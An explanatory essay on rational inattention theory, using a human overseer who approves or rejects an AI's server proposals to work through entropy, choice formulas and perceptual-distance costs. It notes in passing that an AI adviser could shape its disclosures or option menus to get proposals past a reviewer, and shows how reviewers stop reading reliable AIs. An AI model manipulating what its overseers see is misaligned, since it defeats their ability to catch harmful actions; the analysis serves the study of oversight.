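# Rational inattention and how people with limited attention use AI advice

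## Limited attention and how information is measured

Rational inattention is an economic theory about people who have more information available than they can take in. They choose what to learn so as to maximise the value of their decisions minus the cost of processing information. The macroeconomist Christopher Sims began the theory in 1998 to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) surveys its later uses in finance, labour economics and the study of voting. More recently, economists have applied it to people who use advice from artificial intelligence (AI).

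Suppose an AI system that looks after a company's servers proposes an action, such as deleting a set of old files, and attaches a forty-page report on its checks and reasons. An employee, the overseer, has five minutes to approve or reject the proposal. She knows from experience that about 10% of such proposals would do harm. The evidence that would show whether this one is harmful is somewhere in the report, but she can't read forty pages in five minutes. The AI is the adviser, the party that chooses what the overseer sees.

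It is already common for people to receive advice first and then have to spend time and effort to learn anything beyond it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) give two examples in *Does AI Help or Harm?*. A clinician receives an algorithm's risk score and then decides whether to look through more records or order tests, and a worker gets an answer from an AI assistant and decides whether to verify it before passing it on.

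### From Simon to Sims

In a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume lettuce, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon concluded that most of the cost of information falls on readers, and he told his friends to include the cost of reading the *New York Times* when they worked out what it cost them.

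His resulting rule for designers was that a computer or a new office relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it gives out. By that test, the AI's forty pages help the overseer if she would otherwise have gone through thousands of lines of server logs, but burden her if she would otherwise have based her decision on a two-page memo.

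Sims borrowed a measure of information from communications engineering. In papers from 1998 and 2003, he treated a person as a channel of the kind Claude Shannon analysed in his 1948 theory of communication. A channel consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the most information it can carry. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people's actions depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. The overseer is a channel in this sense, with the truth about the proposal as the input and "approve" or "reject" as the output.

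The motive for rational inattention was a puzzle in macroeconomic data, which show people responding slowly and smoothly to changes elsewhere in the economy while their individual behaviour also jumps about at random. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, recalled that economists could match this pattern with costs of changing prices, adjustment costs and delays, but only by building elaborate schemes that were hard to connect to observation. A limit on information flow could in principle produce both the slowness and the randomness with far fewer free parameters. Shannon's measure is also general, since one number describes what a channel can carry whether the message is music, text or a spreadsheet. Sims assumed that a human mind resembles a modem in this respect. He defended the assumption in an appendix to the 1998 paper, and in 2006 he said only that it was intuitively appealing.

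### What the overseer does not know, in bits

The state is the unknown fact that determines which decision is right. In this case, it is whether the proposal is harmful. The overseer's prior is her belief about the state before she opens the report, a 10% probability of harm. Her posterior is her belief after she has updated on whatever she takes in from the report. In the theory, she updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

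Entropy measures how much uncertainty a belief contains. The formula, which Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, sets out for economists, multiplies the probability of each state by the logarithm of that probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. For the overseer's prior:

H = −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

The same uncertainty is 0.325 nats when measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Woodford (2008) explains in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment* that one bit is the amount of information the answer to a well-chosen yes/no question can carry, and that one nat equals 1.44 bits. If half of all proposals were harmful, the overseer's entropy would be exactly one bit, the maximum for two states. It is lower here because she has good reason to expect a harmless proposal.

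0.47 bits is also the most she could learn about whether to approve, however long the report is. A forty-page report takes up about 800,000 bits on a disk, but nearly all of them concern other things.

Entropy is one of several measures of information, and part of the case for it is that only entropy has all four properties that Dean lists: it depends only on the probabilities, it is largest when all states are equally likely, it does not change when a state of probability zero is added, and it is additive. Additivity is the hardest of these to satisfy. Suppose that a harmful proposal does one of four equally likely kinds of harm. The overseer could learn in one step whether the proposal is harmless or which kind of harm it would do, which gives her 0.67 bits. Or she could first learn whether it is harmful, which gives her 0.47 bits, and then, in the 10% of cases where it is, learn the kind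 of harm, which gives her another 2 bits. The total is again 0.47 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.67. If she can only approve or reject, and every kind of harm is equally bad, the last 0.2 bits don't help her decide.

Now suppose she skims the report for five minutes and ends up worried by 80% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Impression after skimming | How often | Posterior probability of harm | Uncertainty left |
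|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 17% | 47% | 0.998 bits |
| Not worried | 83% | 2.4% | 0.164 bits |

Her remaining uncertainty, averaged over the impressions according to how often each occurs, is 0.306 bits. She began with 0.469 bits, so her impression reduces her uncertainty by an average of 0.163 bits, or about a third. This reduction is the mutual information between the state and her impression. In general, the mutual information between two things is the average reduction in the entropy of one from observing the other.

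Uncertainty cannot rise on average across the two impressions, but it can rise after one of them. A worried overseer is less certain than she was before she opened the report, because she has gone from fairly confident to nearly even odds. The posteriors, weighted by the probability of each impression, must also average to the prior of 10%, so skimming cannot make a consistent reasoner more suspicious on average.

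Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. If the overseer approves every proposal, the mutual information between the state and her decision is zero, even if she read all forty pages. An outside observer with a record of what she approved and what turned out to be harmful can therefore estimate how much information reached her decisions. The estimate leaves out anything she noticed but did not use.

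Bits measure how much uncertainty is resolved, regardless of how important it is. Resolving 0.47 bits about a proposal that might wipe out the customer database counts the same as resolving 0.47 bits about one that might misplace a log file. The theory accounts for stakes separately, through the payoffs of the decision.

### Fixed capacity or a price

The limit on attention comes in two versions. Sims's 2003 model has fixed capacity: total mutual information cannot exceed a ceiling, however high the stakes, and the person chooses only how to divide it. Most later work gives attention a price, written λ, and lets the person buy as much information as she finds worthwhile. The overseer then maximises

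net value = decision quality − λ × mutual information

where decision quality, or gross value, is the expected payoff of her final decision before she subtracts her own effort. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines the unit cost as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information, and notes that clearly organised material can make it very low. At a price of zero she learns which option is better and takes it. At a positive price she may sensibly leave some uncertainty alone. Chen and colleagues judge AI advice by decision quality, because the effort is often the overseer's private burden and hard for anyone else to observe.

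The two versions predict the same behaviour for a single decision with fixed payoffs. Woodford points out that each level of capacity corresponds to exactly one price, which is what a little more capacity would be worth to the person. We therefore cannot tell which version describes the overseer from a record of how she treats one sort of proposal under constant conditions.

The two versions imply different behavior when the stakes change. Suppose an overseer has a queue of twenty independent proposals, which would take 9.4 bits to resolve completely, and she absorbs 3 bits. If the stakes double for all twenty, she reads more if she faces a price per bit, but behaves exactly as before if her capacity is fixed. If the stakes rise for only one proposal, an overseer with fixed capacity shifts attention to it from the other nineteen, while one who faces a price reads more about it and no less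 about the rest. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two versions by varying the stakes.

This difference matters to an adviser. Suppose the AI puts the decisive evidence on the first page of half the reports in an overseer's queue. If her capacity is fixed, she will use the attention she saves on the other half, as long as something useful remains to be learned. If she has no fixed limit but each unit of attention takes effort, she may finish early instead. Padding also does different damage in the two cases. Under fixed capacity, every irrelevant paragraph she absorbs displaces something else, perhaps in another report.

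For any single task, Woodford prefers to model attention with a price on information rather than a fixed capacity, arguing that people have far more attention than they give to one task and could shift some to it if it mattered enough. This is compatible with a limit on total attention, and Sims described the price of information as the shadow price of one overall capacity. The price model probably fits an employee who gets occasional approval requests among other duties, while fixed capacity is a better fit for one who spends the whole shift on the approval queue.

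Psychological research suggests that both versions are simplifications. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) note that Daniel Kahneman in 1973 likened attention to a resource that expands somewhat with demand. They also conclude that attention reflects several separate limits at different stages of processing. In a 1957 experiment that they describe, people who heard two passages of prose at once, one in each ear, could follow only one, yet had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. The number of streams mattered more than the total rate, which is hard to explain with a theory that counts only bits. They still think that treating attention as a single resource is often the most productive way to model it in economics.

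Woodford notes that Shannon's theorems concern the average rate at which a channel carries information over long use. They do not determine how much a person can absorb in a particular five minutes. Maćkowiak and colleagues therefore expect rational inattention theory to work best for repeated decisions with plenty of information available. A personnel manager who inspects hundreds of CVs a day knows where on the page to look, but a driver behind a car that bursts a tyre has no time to work out what would be most useful to look at. An overseer reviewing her five-hundredth routine deletion is like the manager. When the AI proposes something she has never seen before, she is more like the driver, and the theory is a weaker guide to what she will do.

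### Missing information and unabsorbed information

Suppose page 31 of the report states that the old files include the only copy of a backup. The overseer has that information on her screen, but if she never reaches page 31, she will decide as if she didn't have it. Suppose instead that the AI never checked for other copies. Then reading the report carefully won't help her, and someone has to check the servers.

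Rational inattention is a theory about information that is available to people but that they don't take in. Woodford (2008), in *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing*, assumes that all facts are equally available to the decision-maker and that only her ability to process them is limited. Maćkowiak and colleagues write that "available information is not internalized information."

Sims warned in 2006 against mixing the processing of available information with the gathering of new information. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, commission a focus group on packaging, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the odds are even beforehand, each yields one bit, but treating these bits as drawn from a common capacity doesn't help. Chen and colleagues are less strict, and their model allows one cost function to cover both reading records and running new tests.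 That suits their purpose, but a cost per bit is much easier to defend for reading than for tests.

Arranging a report better can help the overseer notice information they would otherwise miss, but only investigation or disclosure can supply information the report leaves out.

The purest version of the theory also lets people obtain information in any form they like, as if the overseer could ask any question about the report and get a direct answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) drops this assumption for users of AI tools, who typically face a menu that somebody else designed. In that model, a user can ignore a tool and act on her prior, or process its output at a cost proportional to mutual information. Whoever designs the menu has some power over her decision. An adviser can choose its disclosure policy, the rule for what to show in each state,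 to serve the overseer or to get proposals past her.

### Three views of attention

Economists and psychologists agree that attention is limited but disagree about what directs it. In the Shannon model, people choose what to learn, and the attention required is proportional to the uncertainty removed, measured in bits. Other economists also treat attention as a choice but add perceptual distance, the idea that similar states are harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. An overseer would then find it harder to distinguish two nearly identical file paths than two quite different ones, even if the number of bits were the same. A third view holds that prominent features and habits direct much of attention before people weigh what is worth attending to. A feature is salient if it draws the eye by contrast or prominence, whether or not it matters for the decision, so a red banner on page 1 is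 more salient than a plain sentence on page 31. The three views differ on whether the overseer reads more when more is at stake, which parts of an AI's output she takes in, how accurate advice could lead her to worse decisions, and what an adviser can gain by choosing what she sees. They also differ on whether the way to keep her from missing the sentence on page 31 is to shorten the report, sharpen the contrast between the options, or change the first page.

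## First view: people buy information at a price per bit

In the Shannon model, the only limit on the overseer's reading is the price of attention, λ. She first chooses what to learn, that is, the probability that she forms each possible impression in each state. When she makes this choice, she already knows how she will act on each impression.

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay solved this problem for choices among a finite number of actions, such as approving or rejecting a proposal. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat that version as the benchmark for the theory.

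### Why an impression amounts to a recommendation

Suppose the overseer could finish reading the proposal thinking it is certainly harmless, probably harmless, or probably harmful. She would approve it in either of the first two cases, so telling them apart takes attention without changing what she does. If she stops distinguishing them, she approves the same proposals and absorbs less information.

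Matějka and McKay prove that, in general, each action she ever takes under the best plan goes with exactly one posterior. Entropy is concave, so a blend of two different beliefs is more uncertain than the two beliefs are on average. If two beliefs led to the same action, she could therefore buy less information by blending them.

An impression that always leads to approval might as well be labelled "approve". The overseer therefore acts as if she were buying recommendations from an imperfect source of her own design and then following them. This makes the problem much smaller. We don't have to search through every way of reading a forty-page report, only to find P(a|ω), the probability that she takes action a in state ω. She chooses these probabilities to maximise

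Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_a P(a|ω) u(a,ω) − λ I(a;ω)

Here μ(ω) is the prior probability of state ω, u(a,ω) is the payoff from action a in that state, and I(a;ω) is the mutual information between her action and the state. The double sum is decision quality, and the whole expression is net value.

The five-minute skim described earlier would be a poor plan by this standard. It left the overseer worried about 17% of proposals, and she put the probability of harm for each of those at 47%. If correct approvals and correct rejections are worth the same, she should still approve at 47%. She would therefore approve every proposal, and the 0.163 bits she gained from the skim would not change any of her decisions.

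### The choice formula

The solution is

P(a|ω) = P(a) e^{u(a,ω)/λ} / Σ_b P(b) e^{u(b,ω)/λ}

P(a) is how often she takes action a, averaged across the states, and it is her starting point in each one. If the state didn't affect how often she took each action, her actions would carry no information about it, and her information cost would be zero.

The term e^{u(a,ω)/λ} shifts her choice probabilities from that starting point towards actions with high payoffs in the actual state. This shift takes attention, so she makes it only as far as the payoff justifies. If approving is worth 1 more than rejecting in some state, the odds of approving in that state are e^{1/λ} times what her overall frequencies alone would give. This factor is very large when λ is low and close to 1 when λ is high, in which case she does much the same thing in every state. The sum in the denominator makes the probabilities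 add up to 1.

Her behaviour depends only on the ratio of payoffs to λ, the price of attention, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ. As λ rises without limit, she takes whichever action looked best given what she already believed.

P(a) is part of the solution, and Dean warns against treating it as a fixed parameter. It has to equal the average of P(a|ω) over the states. That requirement isn't enough by itself, because an overseer who approves everything satisfies it trivially, whether or not she should be reading. Dean supplies the missing test. For each action a, compute

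Σ_ω μ(ω) e^{u(a,ω)/λ} / Σ_b P(b) e^{u(b,ω)/λ}

The result must equal 1 for every action she sometimes takes and must not exceed 1 for any action she never takes. If it exceeded 1 for an unused action, she would gain by reading enough to use that action sometimes.

The formula is a version of the multinomial logit, which economists widely use to describe how people choose among products, jobs or ways of travelling to work. The usual derivation assumes that people add random noise to their valuation of each option, and that the noise follows one particular distribution. Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological justification for that distribution. In their own derivation, people make random mistakes because they sensibly stop short of learning everything. When the options look identical beforehand, P(a) is the same for all of them and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit.

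### When she approves without reading

Now let a correct decision be worth 1 and a mistake 0, and let 90% of proposals be harmless. By the formula, the probability that a proposal is harmless must be e^{1/λ} times as high after she approves as after she rejects. The probability that it is harmful must be e^{1/λ} times as high after she rejects as after she approves. Only one pair of posteriors meets both conditions. Whichever decision she reaches, she must believe that it is correct with probability

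e^{1/λ} / (1 + e^{1/λ})

At λ = 0.4 per nat, this is 92.4%. She starts out 90% sure that a proposal is harmless, so she needs only a little evidence to approve it but a lot to reject it. Her posteriors must average to her prior, so she approves 97% of proposals. She catches about 26% of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects about one harmless proposal in 400. She uses only 0.08 bits of information per proposal.

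As the price rises, the confidence she is willing to pay for falls. It drops to 90% at λ = 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455 per nat, or about 0.32 per bit. Above that price, her prior already gives her more confidence in approving than she would pay to get by reading, so she approves without opening the report.

| Price of attention (λ, per nat) | Proposals approved | Harmful proposals caught | Information absorbed | Correct decisions |
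|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 94% | 0.41 bits | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.0% | 68% | 0.25 bits | 96.6% |
| 0.4 | 97.2% | 26% | 0.08 bits | 92.4% |
| 0.455 or more | 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 90.0% |

When the price slightly more than doubles, from 0.2 to 0.455, she goes from catching nearly all the harmful proposals to catching none. If 99% of proposals are harmless, she stops catching any at a much lower price, 1/ln 99 ≈ 0.218.

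Reading also does little for her when she is near the cutoff. At λ = 0.4 it raises her decision quality from 0.900 to 0.924, but after subtracting 0.0226 for the effort of attention, she gains only about 0.0015. An employer who cares only about her decisions gains about sixteen times as much from her reading as she does. She would stop reading if it took slightly more effort or if she cared slightly less about the decisions.

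Matějka and McKay read the formula in another way, which explains why she misses so much. She behaves as if she knew the state, but added a bonus of λ ln P(a) to the payoff of each action and then chose with some noise. At λ = 0.4, the bonus for approving exceeds the bonus for rejecting by 1.41. When a proposal is harmful, rejecting is worth 1 more than approving, but the difference in bonuses outweighs this and she approves 74% of the time. In the model, this is the best she can do given how often the AI is right and how much effort reading takes, though an observer might take it for a prejudice in favour of the AI.

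### When missing a harmful proposal costs more

So far, both kinds of mistake have been equally bad. Deleting the only backup is usually much worse than keeping some files nobody needs, so suppose the payoff for rejecting a harmful proposal is 10 and the other payoffs stay the same. Only the difference between the actions' payoffs matters, so a penalty of 10 for approving a harmful proposal would have the same effect.

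At λ = 1 with the original payoffs, the overseer stops reading when she thinks a proposal is harmless with a probability above e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. With a prior of 90%, she approves everything unread. With the higher payoff, Dean's test says that approving unread is best only if

p × e^{−1} + (1 − p) × e^{10} ≤ 1

where p is the prior probability that the proposal is harmless. The cutoff rises to about 0.99997. She keeps reading, at least a little, until fewer than one proposal in 35,000 is harmful. If approving a harmless proposal were also worth 10, the cutoff would be slightly lower, about 0.99995, because a mistaken rejection would then cost more.

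At the original prior of 90%, she now approves 84% of proposals and misses only about one harmful proposal in 4,000, but she wrongly rejects about 6% of the harmless ones. She absorbs 0.32 bits, two-thirds of all there is to learn, whereas previously she wouldn't open the report at this price.

The response is so large because payoffs enter the formula through an exponential. Experiments can test whether real people react this strongly to a change in stakes. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exponential, since any overseer who can buy information at a price has reason to buy more when the stakes are higher.

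The higher payoff also changes her default to rejecting, since without reading she now expects 1.0 from rejecting and 0.9 from approving. She now rejects whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The five-minute skim, which was worthless before, becomes useful because its result changes her decision. If it leaves her worried, the probability of harm is 47% and she rejects. If not, the probability is 2.4% and she approves.

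### Several quantities at once

Some reports call for several responses, each a matter of degree. Suppose the AI's report also covers three unrelated quantities, and the overseer has to decide how much storage to buy, how long to allow for nightly backups, and how many hours of support to schedule.

For each quantity, let x be the amount by which it differs from what she expected. The right response is ax, where a measures how strongly the response should depend on the quantity. If she responds with y instead, she loses (r/2)(ax − y)², where r measures the stakes. Her prior uncertainty about x follows a normal distribution with variance σ². Under these assumptions, the best thing to acquire is an estimate of x with normally distributed noise, and she chooses only how precise to make it. She then gives the estimate a weight of

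max(0, 1 − λ/(r a²σ²))

and relies on her prior expectation for the rest. Maćkowiak and colleagues write the loss without the one-half, which puts a 2 in front of r in their version of the weight.

The product r a²σ² combines how much is at stake, how much the response depends on the quantity, and how uncertain she is about it. Suppose it is 10 for storage, 4 for backups and 0.5 for support hours. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.75 and 0. If storage needs turn out to be 10 units higher than she expected, she adjusts on average as if they were 9 units higher. She doesn't respond at all to news about support hours, even if the report clearly states the right number.

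Dean describes this allocation as water-filling, a term from engineering. The overseer reads about each quantity until the remaining uncertainty, weighted by importance, falls to λ. For storage, it falls from 10 to 1, which takes 1.66 bits, and for backups it falls from 4 to 1, which takes 1 bit. Support hours start at 0.5, already below λ, so reading about them isn't worthwhile.

If the stakes on storage double, the weight on storage rises to 0.95 and the weight on backups stays at 0.75. If the overseer's capacity were instead fixed at the same 2.66 bits, any extra attention to storage would have to come from backups, and the weight on backups would fall to about 0.65.

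The overseer also undercorrects on average, and she does so most for the quantities that matter least. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that this magnifies differences in importance. If the best response to one quantity is twice as strong as the best response to another, her actual response to the first will be more than twice as strong.

The result changes if a single response depends on several quantities. An overseer who only has to set one storage budget for log files and backups would seek a noisy estimate of their total growth, not separate estimates of each. Some economists rule out learning about the total directly by assumption, because in practice people often have to learn about each component separately.

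### What she looks for in the report

The Shannon overseer reads to find out whether she should change her mind. If she would approve by default, she looks for signs of harm. Ten pages of further reasons to approve are worth nothing to her unless their absence would be a warning. When the payoff for catching harm rises to 10 and she would reject by default, she looks for evidence that the proposal is safe.

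An overseer choosing between two actions needs to know only which side of the line the proposal falls on, so learning how far it is from the line would waste her attention. Other decisions call for more detail in some states than in others. *Introduction to Rational Inattention* (Matějka, 2018) gives the example of a person checking a credit card balance. A wrong impression does more harm when the balance is negative, so she first looks for a minus sign and reads the exact figure only if there is one. Similarly, an overseer deciding how much to spend on protecting the data might first check whether the proposal deletes anything, and read the details only if it does.

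The overseer is less likely to make a mistake when it would do more harm. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who rarely turns down an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but often gets borderline cases wrong. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.4 and a payoff of 1 for a correct decision, the overseer misses 74% of ordinary harmful proposals. If a few proposals did three times as much harm, and were too rare to affect how often she rejects overall, she would miss only about 2% of them.

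This reassuring result holds only if she is reading at all, knows that such proposals exist, and can look for the worst harms as easily as for ordinary ones. If λ is above her cutoff, her overall probability of rejecting is zero, and the formula then makes it zero in every state, however bad.

### Why she reads a reliable AI less

The confidence she requires before approving, e^{1/λ}/(1 + e^{1/λ}), doesn't depend on her prior. If the AI becomes somewhat more or less reliable, she changes how often she approves and how much she reads, but she ends up with the same two posteriors. Economists call this property locally invariant posteriors. It holds as long as the prior lies between the two posteriors, and outside that range she stops reading.

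Suppose λ = 0.2, the AI improves so that 1% of its proposals are harmful instead of 10%, and the overseer knows this.

| | 10% of proposals harmful | 1% of proposals harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Information absorbed per proposal | 0.41 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Harmful proposals caught | 94% | 33% |
| Harmful share of approved proposals | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Harmful approvals per 100,000 proposals | 606 | 667 |
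| Correct decisions | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The AI makes a tenth as many harmful proposals, but the overseer makes the same number of correct decisions, because she uses the whole improvement to read less. Slightly more harmful proposals get through, since almost all of her few mistakes are now wrong approvals. If the AI improves further, so that fewer than 0.67% of its proposals are harmful, she stops reading and approves everything, including the harmful proposals that remain.

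She is better off throughout because she gets equally good decisions for less effort, but someone who depends on those decisions and doesn't share the effort gains nothing from the improvement between 10% and 0.67%. These figures compare two overseers with different expectations about an AI. They don't cover what happens when a person receives advice on a particular case before deciding how much to investigate, which can lead to worse results.

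The overseer reads most when she is unsure what to do, so a less reliable adviser doesn't always get more attention. If nearly all of an AI's proposals were harmful, she would reject them unread. Matějka uses this logic to explain how employers and landlords treat applicants. Employers who invite about one applicant in ten reject by default, so they read more about applicants from groups they expect to be good. Landlords who invite about eight in ten accept by default, so they read more about applicants from groups they distrust.

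### Options she never considers

An overseer who has to choose from a list may ignore some of the options completely. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that the Shannon model implies consideration sets, the subsets of options that people treat as candidates. Earlier work on consideration sets usually assumed that people overlook some options, but in this model the overseer knows about every option and decides that some aren't worth examining.

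Suppose that a server has failed and the AI lists five possible causes, with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%. Exactly one of them is right. The overseer can read the evidence before she chooses one to repair, and she gets 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. Dean gives a cutoff rule for problems of this form. Starting from the most likely option, she keeps adding options to her set as long as the next one's probability exceeds

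(total probability of the options already in the set) / (their number + e^{1/λ} − 1)

At λ = 0.5, the cutoff after the top three causes is 0.9/9.39, or about 9.6%. The fourth cause has a probability of only 7%, so she learns nothing about it and never chooses it. She repairs the top three causes 66%, 25% and 9% of the time, and whichever she picks, she is right 71% of the time. If the fourth cause is the true one, she is always wrong, even if overwhelming evidence for it appears on the same page as the other evidence.

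She starts considering the fourth cause when the price of attention falls below about 0.42, and the fifth when it falls below about 0.30. In this simple setting, she considers the options that are best on their own, but in more complicated settings, whether an option is worth considering depends on the other options.

Matějka and McKay give an example in which adding an option makes an existing one more popular, which can't happen in the standard theory of noisy valuations. We can adapt it to the overseer. At λ = 0.5 and with 10% of proposals harmful, she approves everything without reading the reports. Now the AI adds a bolder option, deleting the files on every server at once, which gains 3 if the deletion is harmless and loses 3 if it is harmful. The stakes are now high enough that she reads the report. She takes the bold option about 90% of the time and rejects the deletion altogether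 about 10% of the time, up from never, which catches nearly all the harmful cases.

In the Shannon model, however, repeating an option does not make people more likely to choose it. The standard logit treats each item on a list as a separate option, so a person who is indifferent between a bus and a train becomes more likely to take a bus if the company paints half of its buses red and half blue. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. In the Shannon model, a traveller who knows that the red and blue buses are equally good has no reason to distinguish them, so she still takes the train half the time. Similarly, an AI could not win the overseer's approval by listing its preferred repair twice under different names, provided the overseer can see that the two are the same.

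### Details with the same consequences

In the Shannon model, the overseer treats the four equally bad kinds of harm from the earlier example as one, because telling them apart doesn't help her decide whether to approve or reject. At λ = 0.4 she catches 26% of each kind, just as she would if there were only one kind.

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression. If each action has the same payoff in one state as in another, merging the two states never changes behaviour, and neither does splitting a state into several that keep each action's payoff the same. They regard this as the sense in which the Shannon model describes an ideal form of limited attention, since the person responds only to information that matters for payoffs.

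The property also implies that moving probability from one kind of harm to another changes nothing if the total stays at 10%. If 9.9% of proposals delete a needed backup and 0.1% cause some equally bad harm that the overseer has almost never seen, she catches the same fraction of both. It also doesn't matter how closely a harmful file path resembles a safe one.

Both predictions would be reasonable if she could ask a knowledgeable colleague "is this harmful?" and get a somewhat reliable answer. They are much less plausible if she has to search the report herself, because she would look in the usual places and recognise familiar problems more easily than unfamiliar ones.

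### The case for a price per bit

A cost proportional to mutual information is a strong assumption, and its supporters defend it with an argument from coding theory. Matějka and McKay suppose that a person learns by asking yes/no questions and that each question has the same cost. The entropy-based cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions. It doesn't matter what the questions are about, because she can arrange them so each removes as much relevant uncertainty as possible.

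The average number of questions the overseer needs matches entropy exactly only when she can combine questions across many cases. She has to ask one question to learn for certain whether a single proposal is harmful, even though her uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. If she takes proposals in pairs and begins by asking whether both are harmless, she needs an average of 0.645 questions per proposal. With groups of three, the best sequence of questions averages 0.533 per proposal. The average approaches 0.47 as the groups grow.

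Dean cites a theorem for decisions where some errors are allowed. It gives the lowest rate of information that keeps the average loss below a chosen level. Like Shannon's other theorems, it applies over many uses. An overseer can get close to that rate only if somebody can tell her whether anything in a whole batch is harmful, and she can't ask that when all she has is a stack of separate forty-page reports.

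Maćkowiak and colleagues accept this limit. They expect entropy to work well when people can ask questions of their choice or when a structured description makes the important features prominent, and less well when people have to scan a screen or count objects. An overseer who can question the AI about its report, and trust the answers, is closer to the conditions where entropy works well than one who has to find page 31 herself.

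The other main argument for the Shannon cost is convenience. The solution to the overseer's problem has a formula, whatever her prior and payoffs. When the overall frequencies P(a) have no simple expression, a standard algorithm from information theory can find them. Maćkowiak and colleagues compare entropy to the Cobb-Douglas production function, a simple formula for how firms turn labour and capital into output. Economists use it as a benchmark but don't believe it is exactly right. Convenience is a good reason to start with the Shannon cost, but it isn't evidence that attention works this way.

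Many of the predictions still hold if the cost is somewhat different. The comparison below draws on Maćkowiak and colleagues, Dean, and Caplin and colleagues.

| Prediction about the overseer | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| She makes random mistakes | Noisy information of any kind |
| She decides more accurately when all stakes rise | A price on information, with no fixed limit on the total |
| She reads more about important and uncertain quantities | Freedom to choose how precisely to learn about each quantity |
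| She ignores some options completely | Wide freedom over what to learn |
| Her confidence after approving stays the same when the AI's reliability changes a little | A family of cost functions that includes the Shannon cost |
| She treats states with equal payoffs alike | Within that family, the Shannon cost alone |
| She follows the choice formula, with the exact cutoffs and percentages given above | The Shannon cost |

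An experiment could therefore contradict the exact percentages, or the equal treatment of states with equal payoffs, without refuting most of the theory. Caplin and colleagues acknowledge in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* that some states are harder to tell apart than others, and they propose broader cost functions that allow for this while keeping the idea that people choose what to learn.

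## Second view: people choose what to learn, but similar things cost more to tell apart

Suppose the AI's report shows the results of 100 safety checks as scattered dots, green for a pass and red for a failure. The overseer should approve if most of the dots are green. She knows that the number of green dots is equally likely to be 40, 49, 51 or 60. In the Shannon model, she is as accurate when there are 51 green dots as when there are 60, although we would expect her to make fewer mistakes with 60.

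*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) gives a version of this example with coloured balls. The prediction follows from the earlier result that a Shannon overseer treats states with the same payoffs alike. How similar two states are doesn't matter to her, even when her decision depends on telling them apart. If the odds are even, telling 50 green dots from 51 takes one bit, the same as telling 50 from 90.

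*Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2020) cites long-standing evidence from psychology experiments in which people judge whether a stimulus is above or below a threshold. As the stimulus increases, the probability of answering "above" rises gradually in an S-shaped curve, even when people's pay jumps at the threshold. The Shannon model predicts a step instead. Dean and Neligh found a similar gradual pattern in an experiment with dots. An optimising person would respond this way only if it were costly to form very different impressions of similar states.

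Economists who take this view keep most of the theory but make the cost depend on perceptual distance. They have proposed several ways to calculate it.

### Other measures of uncertainty

The broadest approach keeps the form of the Shannon cost and replaces entropy. Caplin and colleagues define a cost as posterior-separable if it can be written as

cost = Σ_s P(s) T(γ_s) − T(μ)

Here μ is the prior, γ_s is the posterior after impression s, and P(s) is how often that impression occurs. T is a strictly convex function, so useful information always has a positive cost. If T is λ times negative entropy, the formula gives the Shannon cost.

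Other choices of T can make some distinctions more costly than others. Suppose the AI proposes to delete one of four equally likely folders, logs_0612, logs_0621, mail_0612 or mail_0621, and two of the four are safe to delete. Learning whether it is a logs folder or a mail folder costs 1 per bit, and learning which of two similar names it has costs 3 per bit. If the two logs folders are the safe ones, the overseer only needs to learn the type of folder, which costs 1. If the safe folders are the two ending in 0612, she has to tell similar names apart, which costs 3. Under the Shannon cost, both would cost the same because each takes one bit. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) develops a cost of this kind, in which a person first learns about the group of similar states and then about the states within it.

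If T is the same for every prior, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable. As in the Shannon model, the overseer's confidence after approving then doesn't depend on small changes in the AI's reliability. Researchers have to infer from a person's choices which T describes her when she reads a report. Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, identifies experimental situations in which even the general form is not a compelling assumption.

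### Costs between neighbouring states

Hébert and Woodford narrow down the choice by asking which states resemble each other. They place similar states together in neighbourhoods, which can overlap, and assume that information is costly only when it separates states that share a neighbourhood. With some further assumptions, the cost must be

cost = Σ_i c_i P(N_i) I(s; ω | N_i)

where P(N_i) is the prior probability that the state is in neighbourhood i, c_i is the price of telling its members apart, and the last term is the mutual information between the impression and the state, given that the state is in that neighbourhood. If a single neighbourhood contains every state, this is the Shannon cost.

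In the dots example, suppose the neighbourhoods are the pairs (40, 49), (49, 51) and (51, 60), each with a price of 1 per bit. The table compares two ways of reading that both lead to the right decision 80% of the time.

| Accuracy at 49 or 51 | Accuracy at 40 or 60 | Shannon cost | Neighbourhood cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.278 | 0.139 |
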